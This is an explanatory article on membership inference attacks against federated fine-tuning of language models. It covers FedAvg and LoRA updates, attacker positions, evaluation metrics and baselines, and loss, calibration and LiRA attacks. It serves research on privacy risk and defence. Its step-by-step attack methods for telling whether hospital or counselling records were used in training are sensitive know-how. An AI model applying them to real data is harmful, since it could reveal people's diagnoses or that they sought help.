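# Membership inference against federated fine-tuning of language models, and the effect of local dataset size

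## What is membership inference in federated fine-tuning?

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces the idea to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that published statistics could reveal whether the underlying database contained a specific genome. Shokri and colleagues later applied the attack to neural-network classifiers.

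In federated fine-tuning, several organisations adapt one pre-trained language model together while each keeps its records on its own machines. The participants, or clients, train locally and send their model changes to a central server, which combines them. An attacker may use those changes, or the resulting model, to infer whether a particular record was in the training data.

Hospitals can use federated fine-tuning to train a model on each other's clinical notes without sharing them. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to identify medical problems, tests and drugs in clinical notes, and the relations between them. They simulated the federation by treating note collections from different institutions as separate sites. On one collection, the jointly tuned model found relations with an F1 score (a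 combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.860, compared with an average of 0.648 for models tuned at a single site. Li and colleagues still list membership inference among the remaining risks.

How much an attacker learns depends on how the hospitals chose the notes. If all the notes concern patients with a certain infection, then showing that a patient's note was in the training data also shows that the patient was infected, an example from *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of privacy attacks on machine learning. If the notes are a random sample of all admissions, the same finding reveals only that the patient had been in one of the hospitals. Counselling records are especially sensitive because the existence of a record shows that someone sought help. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (Xue, Tu and colleagues,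 2026) presents a federated system for counselling dialogues held by hospitals, clinics and online platforms, though the system was trained on synthetic dialogues.

### One round of training

In each round of federated training, the server sends the current global model to the clients, each client trains it on local records and returns an update, and the server averages the updates into a new global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) gave the two standard methods for the training and averaging steps in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

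Suppose there are $K$ clients, all taking part. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ records, and $N = \sum_k n_k$ is the total. Let $w_t$ stand for the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, and $F_k(w)$ for the average loss, or prediction error, on client $k$'s records. In FedSGD each client computes a single gradient, $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, which has one number per trainable parameter and gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The server steps the other way, with a step size set by the learning rate $\eta$:

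$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, g_k$$

FedAvg lets each client do more work before it reports back. The client splits its records into batches of $b$ records and takes a gradient step on each batch in turn:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; \text{batch})$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on that batch. After $E$ passes over the data, which amounts to $E\,n_k/b$ steps, it returns the resulting parameters $w^k_{t+1}$. The server then averages the local models:

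$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

With one pass and the whole local dataset as a single batch, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD.

The weight $n_k/N$ matters for privacy as well as accuracy. A client with 200 of 5,000 records contributes 4% of the average, so it has little influence on the global model. But the server applies the weight after receiving the update, so it receives even a small client's update unscaled.

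Researchers use the name FedSGD for more than one procedure. In *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each client computes its gradient on one batch, and every client has the same weight, $1/K$. The attacker therefore tries to determine whether a record was in the data that the client used in the current round, which may be a small part of what the client holds.

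### Which parameters leave the client

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, so each update is as large as the model itself. In the hospital case, each site would send 8.03 billion parameters, or about 30 gigabytes, in each round. Most federated work on language models therefore freezes the pre-trained parameters and trains a small set of new ones.

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, did this with adapters, small modules that they inserted between the frozen layers. An adapter takes the hidden vector $h$, the list of $d$ numbers by which a layer represents a token or text, squeezes it into $r$ numbers, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ and expands the result again:

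$$\text{Adapter}(h) = h + W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{down}}\,h)$$

Because $r$ is much smaller than $d$, the two matrices are small. Houlsby and colleagues' adapters scored 80.0 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while training 3.6% as many parameters per task. Houlsby and colleagues also trained the layer-normalisation parameters and the final classification layer. In a federated version of this set-up, the client would send those too.

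LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the sequence of layers as it is. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, add to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. $B$ starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before. The saving is large. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, but at $r = 16$ the two factors have 131,072 between them. Li and colleagues used LoRA at this rank, and each of their sites sent 41.9 million parameters per round, about 0.5% of the model.

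Averaging clients' LoRA factors separately introduces an error, because the product of the averaged factors generally differs from the average of the products $B_kA_k$. *DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) avoids this error by stacking the clients' matrices side by side and sending the stack to every client. Because the stack keeps each client's factors in a separate block, participants receive one another's individual factors rather than only an average, although each client adds noise to its factors before sending them.

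A client that sends only 0.5% of the parameters may reveal more about its data than that small share suggests. *Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Federated Large Language Models* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) treated this as an open question, because the added layers might introduce weaknesses of their own, and its attacks on language models succeeded using only the trainable layers. *FISGuard* (Jiang and Shen, 2026) also warns that the gradients of adapters and LoRA matrices, though small, can carry information about the records used to compute them.

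### The membership game

Researchers define the attacker's task precisely as a game, an approach they took from cryptography. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) gives the standard game for a single model. The version for one client in a federation runs as follows.

1. A referee draws client $k$'s dataset of $n_k$ records from some population of texts.
2. The referee flips a fair coin. On heads, the target is a record picked at random from that dataset. On tails, it is a fresh record from the same population that is not in the dataset.
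3. The client trains, and the attacker receives whatever its position in the system provides.
4. The attacker, who holds the target record and its correct label, guesses how the coin fell.

An attacker who ignores the model guesses correctly half the time, and accuracy, attack advantage and AUC are different measures of how much better an attacker does than that. Members and non-members must come from the same population. If the non-members were, say, more recent notes or notes from another specialty, an attacker could tell them apart from the text alone.

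In the attack by Vu and colleagues, the attacker is the server, which instead learns the target before training starts. It can then design the model it sends to the client around that target.

An attacker who wins the game learns only whether a particular record was in the training data. Deng and colleagues count a hit only if the target exactly matches a training record, so a paraphrase or a similarly worded note does not qualify. Salem and colleagues distinguish inference about a record from inference about a subject, meaning a person who may have contributed several records. If an attacker correctly finds that one of a patient's notes was not used, the dataset may still contain a dozen others from the same patient. They also point out that choosing the target at random measures the average risk, and that the risk for unusual records can be considerably higher.

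In the game above, the attacker must decide whether a record was in this client's data. An attacker who has only the global model can more easily determine whether the record was in any client's data. The answers can differ because a note from hospital B is a non-member with respect to hospital A but a member with respect to the federation. Since the global model was trained on data from both hospitals, it may fit their notes equally well, and an attacker may then detect that the note was in the training data without knowing which hospital it came from.

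*Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) considers an attack in which the server, given a record known to be in the training data, tries to identify which client supplied it. The extended version, *Source Inference Attacks* (2023), derives a rule that assigns the record to the client whose local model has the lowest loss on it. The rule beats random guessing whenever a client's model behaves differently on its own training data than the other clients' models do. In a federation of two, a participant hardly needs the rule, because any training record that isn't its own must belong to the other participant.

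Membership inference also differs from extraction, where an attacker gets a model to output training text, and from reconstruction, where an attacker rebuilds training records from a model or its updates. Both give the attacker new text, whereas in membership inference the attacker already has the text and learns only whether it was used in training. A federation could therefore prevent attackers from reading its notes and still let an insurer who already has a copy of a note confirm that its subject is one of the infected patients.

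### Who the attacker may be

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) classifies attackers by what they observe and whether they interfere. A passive attacker follows the protocol and only watches, while an active one alters what others receive. An outsider who arrives after training brings the number of positions to four.

| Attacker | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can alter | Membership question most directly in reach |
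|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider querying the final model | Outputs for inputs of their choice | Nothing | Some client's data |
| Another client | The global model in every round, including its weights | Nothing if passive; its own updates if active | Some other client's data |
| Observing server | Each client's update in every round, and the global model | Nothing | This client's data |
| Server that alters the model | The same, with updates computed on a model that it has prepared | The model sent to clients | This client's data |

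Each party's access can change. An outsider can inspect the weights if the organisations publish the final model. Secure aggregation limits the server to the sum of the clients' updates, and differential privacy adds noise to what every party sees.

Nasr and colleagues measured how the attacker's position affects membership inference against an image classifier, using a test on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. A passive participant identified members and non-members with 72.2% accuracy and a passive server with 79.2%. When they interfered with training, the participant reached 76.7% and the server 82.1%, or 87.3% if the server also cut one participant off from the others' updates. One would expect the server to do better, because it sees the individual updates and a participant sees only their combination.

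The percentages are a poor guide to language models because fine-tuning involves fewer repeated updates on the same records, and Nasr and colleagues attribute much of their success to those updates. Deng and colleagues found that BERT-Base, a small language model, had nearly converged after one pass over a sentiment dataset, while an image network needed more than twenty passes over its own data. Li and colleagues used only two rounds of aggregation for their hospital model.

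### Three sizes that are easy to confuse

Local dataset size, $n_k$, is the number of training records that client $k$ holds. Batch size, $b$, is the number of records used in one gradient step. Total data size, $N$, is the number of records that all clients hold together. They need separate names because each can change while the others stay fixed, and "more data" could mean an increase in any of them.

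Suppose three hospitals have 200, 800 and 4,000 notes, so $N$ is 5,000. Under FedAvg with one local pass in batches of four, the first hospital's update results from 50 gradient steps and the third's from 1,000. Under FedSGD as McMahan and colleagues define it, each hospital sends one gradient averaged over all its notes, 200 for the first and 4,000 for the third. Under the version of FedSGD that Deng and colleagues use, each hospital's update in a given round reflects only one batch of four notes, even though $n_k$ is twenty times larger for the third hospital than for the first.

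If a fourth hospital joins, $N$ grows and the first hospital still has 200 notes. Dividing a fixed collection among more clients lowers $n_k$ and leaves $N$ unchanged. Li and colleagues did this to test model performance, splitting their pooled training data into as many as ten random shards. The same design can be used to measure leakage, but the number of clients and each client's weight in the average change along with $n_k$. Varying the batch size $b$ is a different experiment. Stronger leakage at a batch size of 4 than at 64 is evidence about the effect of $b$, and it applies to small clients only where the batch is the client's entire dataset.

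## How is an attack compared with guessing?

Most membership inference attacks give each record a score, and the attacker labels every record that scores above a chosen threshold a "member". To test an attack, researchers run it on records whose membership they know and compare the result with that of guessing without looking at the model.

### Four measures from one table

Suppose a hospital tests an attack on ten notes, five that it used for training and five that it did not.

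| Notes | Attack scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| Members | 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30 |
| Non-members | 0.75, 0.50, 0.40, 0.35, 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.60, the attacker correctly identifies three of the five members, a true positive rate of 60%, and wrongly labels one of the five non-members as a member, a false positive rate of 20%. It classifies seven of the ten correctly, so its accuracy is 70%.

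Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, defined attack advantage as twice the accuracy minus one, which on a balanced test equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate:

$$2 \times 0.70 - 1 = 0.60 - 0.20 = 0.40$$

AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the fraction of member/non-member pairs in which the member scores higher. There are 25 pairs here. From the highest-scoring member to the lowest, the members outscore 5, 5, 4, 4 and 1 non-members, so the AUC is 19/25, or 0.76.

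To measure the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, the attacker first limits the share of non-members wrongly identified as members. If the limit is zero, the threshold must be above 0.75. Two of the five members score above it, so the true positive rate is 40%. Researchers usually set the limit at 1% or 0.1%, which requires many more non-members, because one mistake among five gives a false positive rate of 20%.

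An attacker who guesses flags members and non-members at the same rate. Guessing therefore gives an accuracy of 50%, an advantage of 0 and an AUC of 0.5. At a false positive rate of 1%, it finds 1% of the members.

The measures can rank attacks differently. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* reports a simple attack on an image classifier that labels the images with the lowest loss as training members. It was right 60% of the time on a balanced test, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it found no members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker would be most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. It was always right about the 1% with the highest loss, so it was good at recognising images that had not been in the training data.

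Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found a similar reversal between two attacks. One applied a single threshold to all images. The other was a version of LiRA, which uses shadow models to account for some records being easier to predict than others. The single-threshold attack had the higher AUC, 0.60 against 0.56, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it found 0.1% of the members, the same as guessing, while LiRA found 3.3%.

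*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) uses accuracy on a balanced test when false positives and missed members are about equally harmful, and the true positive rate at a low false positive rate when false positives are much worse. Accuracy can also obscure a high risk to a few people. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about anyone, but only the first is useful to an attacker.

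### When guessing does not score 50%

The 50% baseline holds only when the test has equal numbers of members and non-members. On a test with 220 members and 180 non-members, an attacker who always answers "member" scores 55%. Balanced accuracy removes this effect by averaging the attacker's accuracy on members and on non-members. Always answering "member" scores 100% on members and 0% on non-members, which averages to 50%. AUC does not depend on the proportion of members either, nor does advantage when calculated from the true and false positive rates.

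Guessing is right half the time whether the model classifies texts or summarises them. The attacker has to say whether a text was in the training data, and the referee's coin makes both answers equally likely. This is separate from the chance of guessing the model's output, such as one in four for a classifier with four topics. The task does affect the attack scores, since a classifier gives a probability for one label and a summariser gives one for each successive piece of text.

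An attack's score can differ greatly between datasets even when the guessing baseline is the same. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on AG News, a common classification dataset, and XSum, a common summarisation dataset. They treated both as plain text and used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from each. At a false positive rate of 1%, where guessing would find 1% of the members, their attack found 39.4% in AG News and 82.6% in XSum.

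The baseline is different when an attacker tries to identify which of $K$ clients holds a record. If every client is equally likely to hold it, as *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* assumes, a random guess is right with probability $1/K$, or 33% for three hospitals. If the hospitals hold 200, 800 and 4,000 notes and the test draws notes at random from all 5,000, an attacker who always names the largest hospital is right 80% of the time. A fair test either draws the same number of notes from each hospital or compares the attack's accuracy with 80%.

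### Why small clients are hard to measure

The score from pure guessing varies from test to test, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. On a balanced test with $m$ records, about 95% of guessers have an accuracy within

$$0.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{m}}$$

With 50 members and 50 non-members, random guessing usually scores between roughly 40% and 60%. An accuracy of 58% is therefore no evidence of leakage, since guessing does at least that well about one time in fifteen. With 5,000 of each, the range narrows to about 49% to 51%, and 58% would be far outside it.

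A test cannot contain more members than the client has training records, so small clients, which are expected to leak most, are also the hardest to measure. If an attack's true accuracy on a client is 55%, a test needs about 780 records, half of them members, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the attack from guessing. A client with 200 training records cannot supply 390 members. Some researchers leave out small clients. Németh and colleagues, for example, exclude those with fewer than 400 records.

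The formula above relies on an approximation that works badly for rates near zero, which are common when false accusations must be rare. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, use exact, or Clopper–Pearson, intervals instead. Suppose an attack finds $x$ of $P$ members. The lower end of the 95% interval is the true rate at which finding $x$ or more would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper end is the rate at which finding $x$ or fewer would have that probability. If $B(q; a, b)$ is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $q$, the interval is

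$$B(0.025;\, x,\, P-x+1) \;<\; \text{TPR} \;<\; B(0.975;\, x+1,\, P-x)$$

| Members found | Estimated true positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 3.3% to 21.8% |
| 500 of 5,000 | 10% | 9.2% to 10.9% |

An attack that finds none of 50 members could still have a true positive rate as high as 7.1%. Likewise, an attack that accuses none of 50 non-members could have a false positive rate as high as 7.1%, so a test of that size cannot establish a true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

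Pooling small clients gives a more precise estimate. If 40 clients each have 50 members and 50 non-members, the pooled test set has 4,000 records, and the accuracy of guessing stays between about 48.5% and 51.5%. But the pooled accuracy is an average for clients of that size, and it may hide one badly exposed client. The formula also gives too narrow a range, because records from the same client share a training run and their results are not fully independent. It is safer to compute each client's accuracy separately and base the interval on how much those accuracies differ.

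Training involves chance, for example in the order of the records, which a program controls through a number called the seed. Tobaben and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers with six seeds and reported the median result together with the lowest and highest ends of the six exact intervals. Attacking the same 50 records under ten seeds averages out the randomness in training, but the result still depends on which 50 records the client holds, so it is not equivalent to testing 500 records. Using a new random split of the data in each run reduces the effect of both. Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 models on different halves of their data, so that every record was a member for exactly 128 of them.

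Repeated runs matter most for claims about individual records. Jebreel and Sánchez cite a comparison of six leading attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, in which two runs of the same attack typically agreed on less than 40% of the records that either run flagged. An attack can therefore have a stable true positive rate but flag different records each time.

### When members are rare

In practice, most records an attacker checks are likely to be non-members. Suppose an insurer checks 10,000 notes, of which 100 were in a hospital's training data, using an attack with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. The attack correctly flags 10 of the 100 members and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so 10 of the 109 flagged notes, about 9%, are members. On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, 10 of every 11 records flagged by the same attack would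 be members.

The share of accusations that are right is called precision. If $\pi$ is the share of members among the candidates, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

A small client is partly protected because few of the candidate records are in its training data. Suppose a region has 20,000 notes that could have been in a hospital's training data. A hospital that trained on 200 of them has $\pi = 1\%$, and one that trained on 4,000 has $\pi = 20\%$. With the rates above, 9% of accusations are correct for the small hospital and 71% for the large one. For its accusations to be equally reliable, an attack on the small hospital needs a much higher ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate.

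*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) counts an attack as reliable only if its precision is at least 95% when 10% of candidates are members. It argues that below this threshold, someone the attack identifies as a member can plausibly deny having been in the data. An attack that finds 10% of the members would need a false positive rate below 0.06% to reach that precision.

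That is a reasonable standard for proof, but an attacker may not need proof. An accusation that is right 9% of the time still makes membership nine times as likely as before, and Jebreel and Sánchez accept that weak accusations can provide targets for further investigation. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* prefers to report the true and false positive rates because $\pi$ is often unknown. Readers can use these rates to calculate the precision for any $\pi$.

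### Thresholds chosen on the test data

In the table of ten notes, a threshold of 0.60 gave an accuracy of 70%. Lowering it to 0.52 correctly labels one more member without mislabeling another non-member, which raises accuracy to 80%. But only someone who already knew which notes were members could tell that 0.52 was better. A real attacker has to set the threshold using other data, such as the scores from shadow models.

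Jebreel and Sánchez compared two ways of setting an attack's threshold, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001% on an image classifier they had trained with standard precautions against overfitting. When they chose the threshold using the target model's own data, their strongest attack produced no false positives, so its precision was 100% however rare members were. When they chose it using shadow models, the false positive rate averaged 0.033%, and precision fell to 67% when 1% of candidates were members. The results also varied widely between target models.

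Federated training produces a new model in every round, which gives another way to choose the best result after seeing the scores. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025), which presents an attack on federated learning, defines attack accuracy as the accuracy in the best-performing round. This may matter little on a large test, but with 100 records, the best of 20 independent rounds of pure guessing would average about 59% accuracy. Scores from successive rounds are usually correlated, which reduces this inflation, but choosing the round in advance or on separate records avoids it.

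### Telling the texts apart without the model

The membership game draws members and non-members from the same population. Yeom and colleagues showed that any advantage over guessing must then come from access to the model. If a test draws the two groups from different populations, an attack can beat 50% accuracy using the texts alone.

Researchers use a bag-of-words classifier to check whether members and non-members can be told apart without the model. The classifier uses only how often each word occurs in a text. They train it on some of the labelled members and non-members and test it on the rest. If the split was random, its AUC should be near 0.5. If the AUC is much higher, an attack could succeed on the same test without detecting any leakage.

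The check undermined several apparent successes against language models' pre-training data. Researchers seldom control what goes into pre-training, so many had treated older texts as members and texts published after the model's training as non-members. One such test, WikiMIA, compares Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 with pages from 2023 onwards. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, looked for dates in the text and answered "member" if none was later than 2022. At a false positive rate of 5%, this method found 52.3% of the members and a bag-of-words classifier found 94.7%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack, which had access to a model. Their model-free methods beat the best reported attack on all eight datasets they examined.

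Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same conclusion in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*. Their bag-of-words classifier had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.99 on six published datasets. One dataset contained old books added to Project Gutenberg before or after a model's release, with the two groups matched by original publication year. The classifier still separated the groups almost perfectly, because the site's template text had changed. Even without the first and last tenth of each book, its AUC was 0.89.

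Meeus and colleagues then tested the classifier and the attacks on the Pile, a public training collection whose makers had set aside test documents at random. The classifier's score fell to about 0.5, and the attacks' scores fell to between 0.47 and 0.54 against a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Much of the earlier success had therefore come from differences between the texts.

Fine-tuning is easier to test properly, since researchers can split a dataset at random and train on one part. In *SOFT*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran a bag-of-words check alongside their attacks on fine-tuned models, and most of the attacks had an AUC above 0.8. One of their seven datasets was a version of the Pile's GitHub data on which Meeus and colleagues' classifier had reached an AUC of 0.68, so 0.5 is too low a baseline for those results.

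The trouble with the GitHub data came from an attempt to remove duplicates. A non-member that shares long passages with the training data may look like a member, which makes attacks look weaker. In the Pile's random split, an average of 32.5% of the seven-token sequences in Wikipedia non-members also occurred among the members, and the overlap in GitHub code was 76.9%. Removing the overlapping non-members leaves mostly unusual ones, which a classifier can then recognise. In one test, removing every non-member with more than 20% overlap raised the bag-of-words AUC from 0.48 to 0.78 on medical papers and from 0.51 to 0.86 on GitHub.

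Hospital notes have the same problem when doctors copy text from one visit to the next. Removing duplicates before the random split avoids it, because the removal then affects future members and non-members alike.

A test can be flawed even when a bag-of-words classifier scores near 0.5 on it, because the classifier ignores word order and may miss differences that affect only a few unusual records. For the LAION-MI test, researchers selected member and non-member image captions that were hard to tell apart on average. Das and colleagues still identified 8.9% of the members from words alone at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best attack on a model. The check is also imprecise on small tests. With 50 members and 50 non-members, the AUC of a classifier that has learned nothing can fall anywhere between about 0.39 and 0.61. For small datasets, Das and colleagues used ten-fold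 cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine.

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also runs its attack against a model trained on entirely different data, and counts only how much more accurate the attack is against the target model. In a federation, one could train a second global model without the client being tested and repeat the attack on it. If the attack is right 70% of the time against the real model and 65% against the substitute, only the five-point difference can come from the client's participation.

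### When clients write differently

Federations make these false signals especially likely because organisations differ in what they record and how they write it. Suppose one hospital's doctors use abbreviations and another's write full sentences. If a researcher takes the first hospital's training notes as members and the second hospital's notes as non-members, a bag-of-words classifier can easily separate them. An attack on the model may also separate them, because training on the first hospital's notes probably makes the model better at predicting all text in that style, including notes outside the training data. The attack would then detect the hospital's style and might fail to distinguish its training notes from its other notes.

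The non-members should therefore come from the same client as the members, through a random split of that client's records. A small client has few records to spare for this. If a hospital with 200 notes sets aside 100 as non-members, it trains on only 100, and the split has halved the local dataset size, whose effect the researcher wants to measure.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (2021) gives some evidence of how much such differences matter, though for brain scans rather than text. Participants in a federation attacked one another, and the attacks were more successful when their data were more similar. When all participants had similar data in similar amounts, every attack succeeded. When their data differed, accuracy ranged from about 32% to 83% across pairs. On a balanced test, 32% is far from guessing, since reversing every answer would give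 68%. This suggests that the attacker was detecting some difference between the groups of scans other than membership.

Differences between clients also raise the baseline for attacks that ask which client holds a record. An attacker who knows each hospital's writing style may identify a note's hospital from the text alone far more often than the $1/K$ expected from random guessing. Such differences probably also help the loss-based rule in *Source Inference Attacks*. A fair baseline would therefore be a classifier that assigns notes to hospitals by their wording, without access to any of the fine-tuned models.

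## How do a text classifier and a summariser reveal their training records?

Fine-tuning lowers a model's loss on its training records, usually more than on similar records it has not seen. An attacker who can query the finished model can look for that difference in its outputs. The simplest case is a model that one organisation has fine-tuned on its own data, so that every training record comes from the same dataset.

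### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to sort notes by specialty, and an attacker holds a note $x$ and its correct label $y$. The fine-tuned model gives that label the probability $p_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x)$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The simplest attack answers "member" if the loss is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$-\log p_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x) < \tau$$

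A note may have a low loss only because it is easy to predict. Any competent model will assign a low loss to a routine cardiology note, even one it wasn't trained on, so an attacker who looks only at the loss will often mistake easy non-members for members and miss difficult members.

Calibration corrects for difficulty by comparing the fine-tuned model with the pre-trained model it started from, which is often public. The score is the increase in log-probability:

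$$s(x, y) = \log p_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{pre}}(y \mid x)$$

An attacker can use the pre-trained model as the reference only if it can already give the label a probability, as a generative model can when the label is a word. If fine-tuning adds a new classification layer, as is usual with BERT, the pre-trained model has no comparable output, so the attacker has to train a reference model instead.

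Calibration has a weakness of its own. Fine-tuning teaches the model the task as well as the individual records, so the probability of the correct label also rises for non-members. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, estimates how much of the rise comes from the record itself:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on data like the target's and includes the record in the training data of half of them.
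2. The attacker queries each shadow model with the record and converts the probability $p$ of the correct label into $\varphi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Probabilities bunch together near 1, whereas $\varphi$ roughly follows a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{in}}$, and another to the scores from models trained without it.
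4. The attacker computes $\varphi$ for the target model and compares its density under the two distributions:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\varphi;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\varphi;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

The table applies all three scores to three invented notes, with every standard deviation set to 0.5.

| | Rare-disease note (member) | Routine note (non-member) | Abbreviated note (non-member) |
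|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct label, fine-tuned model | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Loss | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Probability of correct label, pre-trained model | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Calibrated score | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| $\varphi$, fine-tuned model | 1.39 | 3.18 | 1.10 |
| Mean $\varphi$, shadow models trained with the note | 1.4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Mean $\varphi$, shadow models trained without it | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
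| Likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ | 7.0 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

The routine note looks most like a member when the notes are ranked by loss alone. Calibration corrects that error but ranks the abbreviated note first, because the model has learned the hospital's abbreviations from other notes. LiRA ranks the true member first. It gives the abbreviated note a low likelihood ratio because shadow models that never saw that note also learned the abbreviations. If the prior probability of membership is 50%, a likelihood ratio of 7 raises it to 87.5%.

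As Ilić and colleagues point out, LiRA can require hundreds of shadow models, and the attacker also needs data similar to the target's. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, which introduced LiRA, also describes a version that takes less computation. It trains shadow models only on data that excludes the candidate record, so the attacker can reuse the same models for every candidate.

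Calibrating against a single reference model fine-tuned on similar data takes even less computation. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using a three-billion-parameter Llama model they had fine-tuned on patients' questions and doctors' answers. Calibrating against the pre-trained model gave an AUC of 0.796, while calibrating against a much smaller model fine-tuned on other records from the same dataset gave 0.870. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, neither method found more than 2% of the members.

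The reference model's training data must be very similar to the target model's fine-tuning data. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) attacked models fine-tuned on one news collection, using a reference model trained on another. The pre-trained model generally worked better as a reference. They call calibration against the pre-trained model LiRA, although it involves no shadow models, so results under that name are not always comparable.

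### What a classifier's outputs reveal

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can still guess membership better than chance if the classifier is more accurate on its training data. Suppose it correctly labels 99% of members and 85% of non-members. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the label is right has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 85%, which gives 57% accuracy on a balanced test. The label's probability gives the attacker more information, but it helps less as the model becomes confident about everything. If nearly every note gets a probability above 0.99 for its correct label, members and non-members have almost the same loss.

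Ran and colleagues tested classification on AG News, in which each article is labelled with one of four topics. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 with LoRA on 10,000 articles for three epochs (passes over the data), then attacked 512 members and 512 non-members. The loss threshold had an AUC of 0.648, and calibration against the pre-trained model raised it to 0.705. Their best attack reached 0.765. It used only the least likely tokens (words or pieces of words) in each text, measured how likely each was relative to the other tokens the model could have predicted, and compared the result with the pre-trained model's.

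Those scores cover the tokens of the article as well as the label, so they do not show how much the label's probability alone reveals. The attacker can score the article only because a generative model assigns a probability to any text, whereas a conventional classifier returns probabilities only for the four topics.

Leakage also depended on the model and the length of training. On the same classification task, the best attack had an AUC of 0.603 against GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 0.721 against Pythia (2.8 billion). After ten epochs, the best attacks came close to an AUC of 1.0, especially against Llama-2. Ran and colleagues based their main results on three epochs because the models still predicted validation data well at that point, and an organisation would have little reason to train longer.

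### What a summariser's outputs reveal

For a document $x$ and a reference summary $y$ of $T$ tokens, such as one that a doctor wrote, the attacker can average the loss over the summary:

$$\ell(x, y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the summary's tokens before position $t$. Averaging over tokens can combine many weak signals into a stronger one. Suppose training on a record raises each token's log-probability by a tenth of its standard deviation. An attack on a single token would have an AUC of only 0.53. If the variation were independent from token to token, averaging over 50 tokens would raise the AUC to 0.69, and averaging over 100 would raise it to 0.76. The real gain is smaller because the variation is correlated, since a note that is hard to summarise tends to have many improbable tokens in its summary.

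Many services return only the generated text. The attacker can then compare the generated summary with the reference summary, since a model trained on a document and its reference summary is likely to match that reference more closely. ROUGE scores measure the overlap by counting the words and word sequences that the two summaries share.

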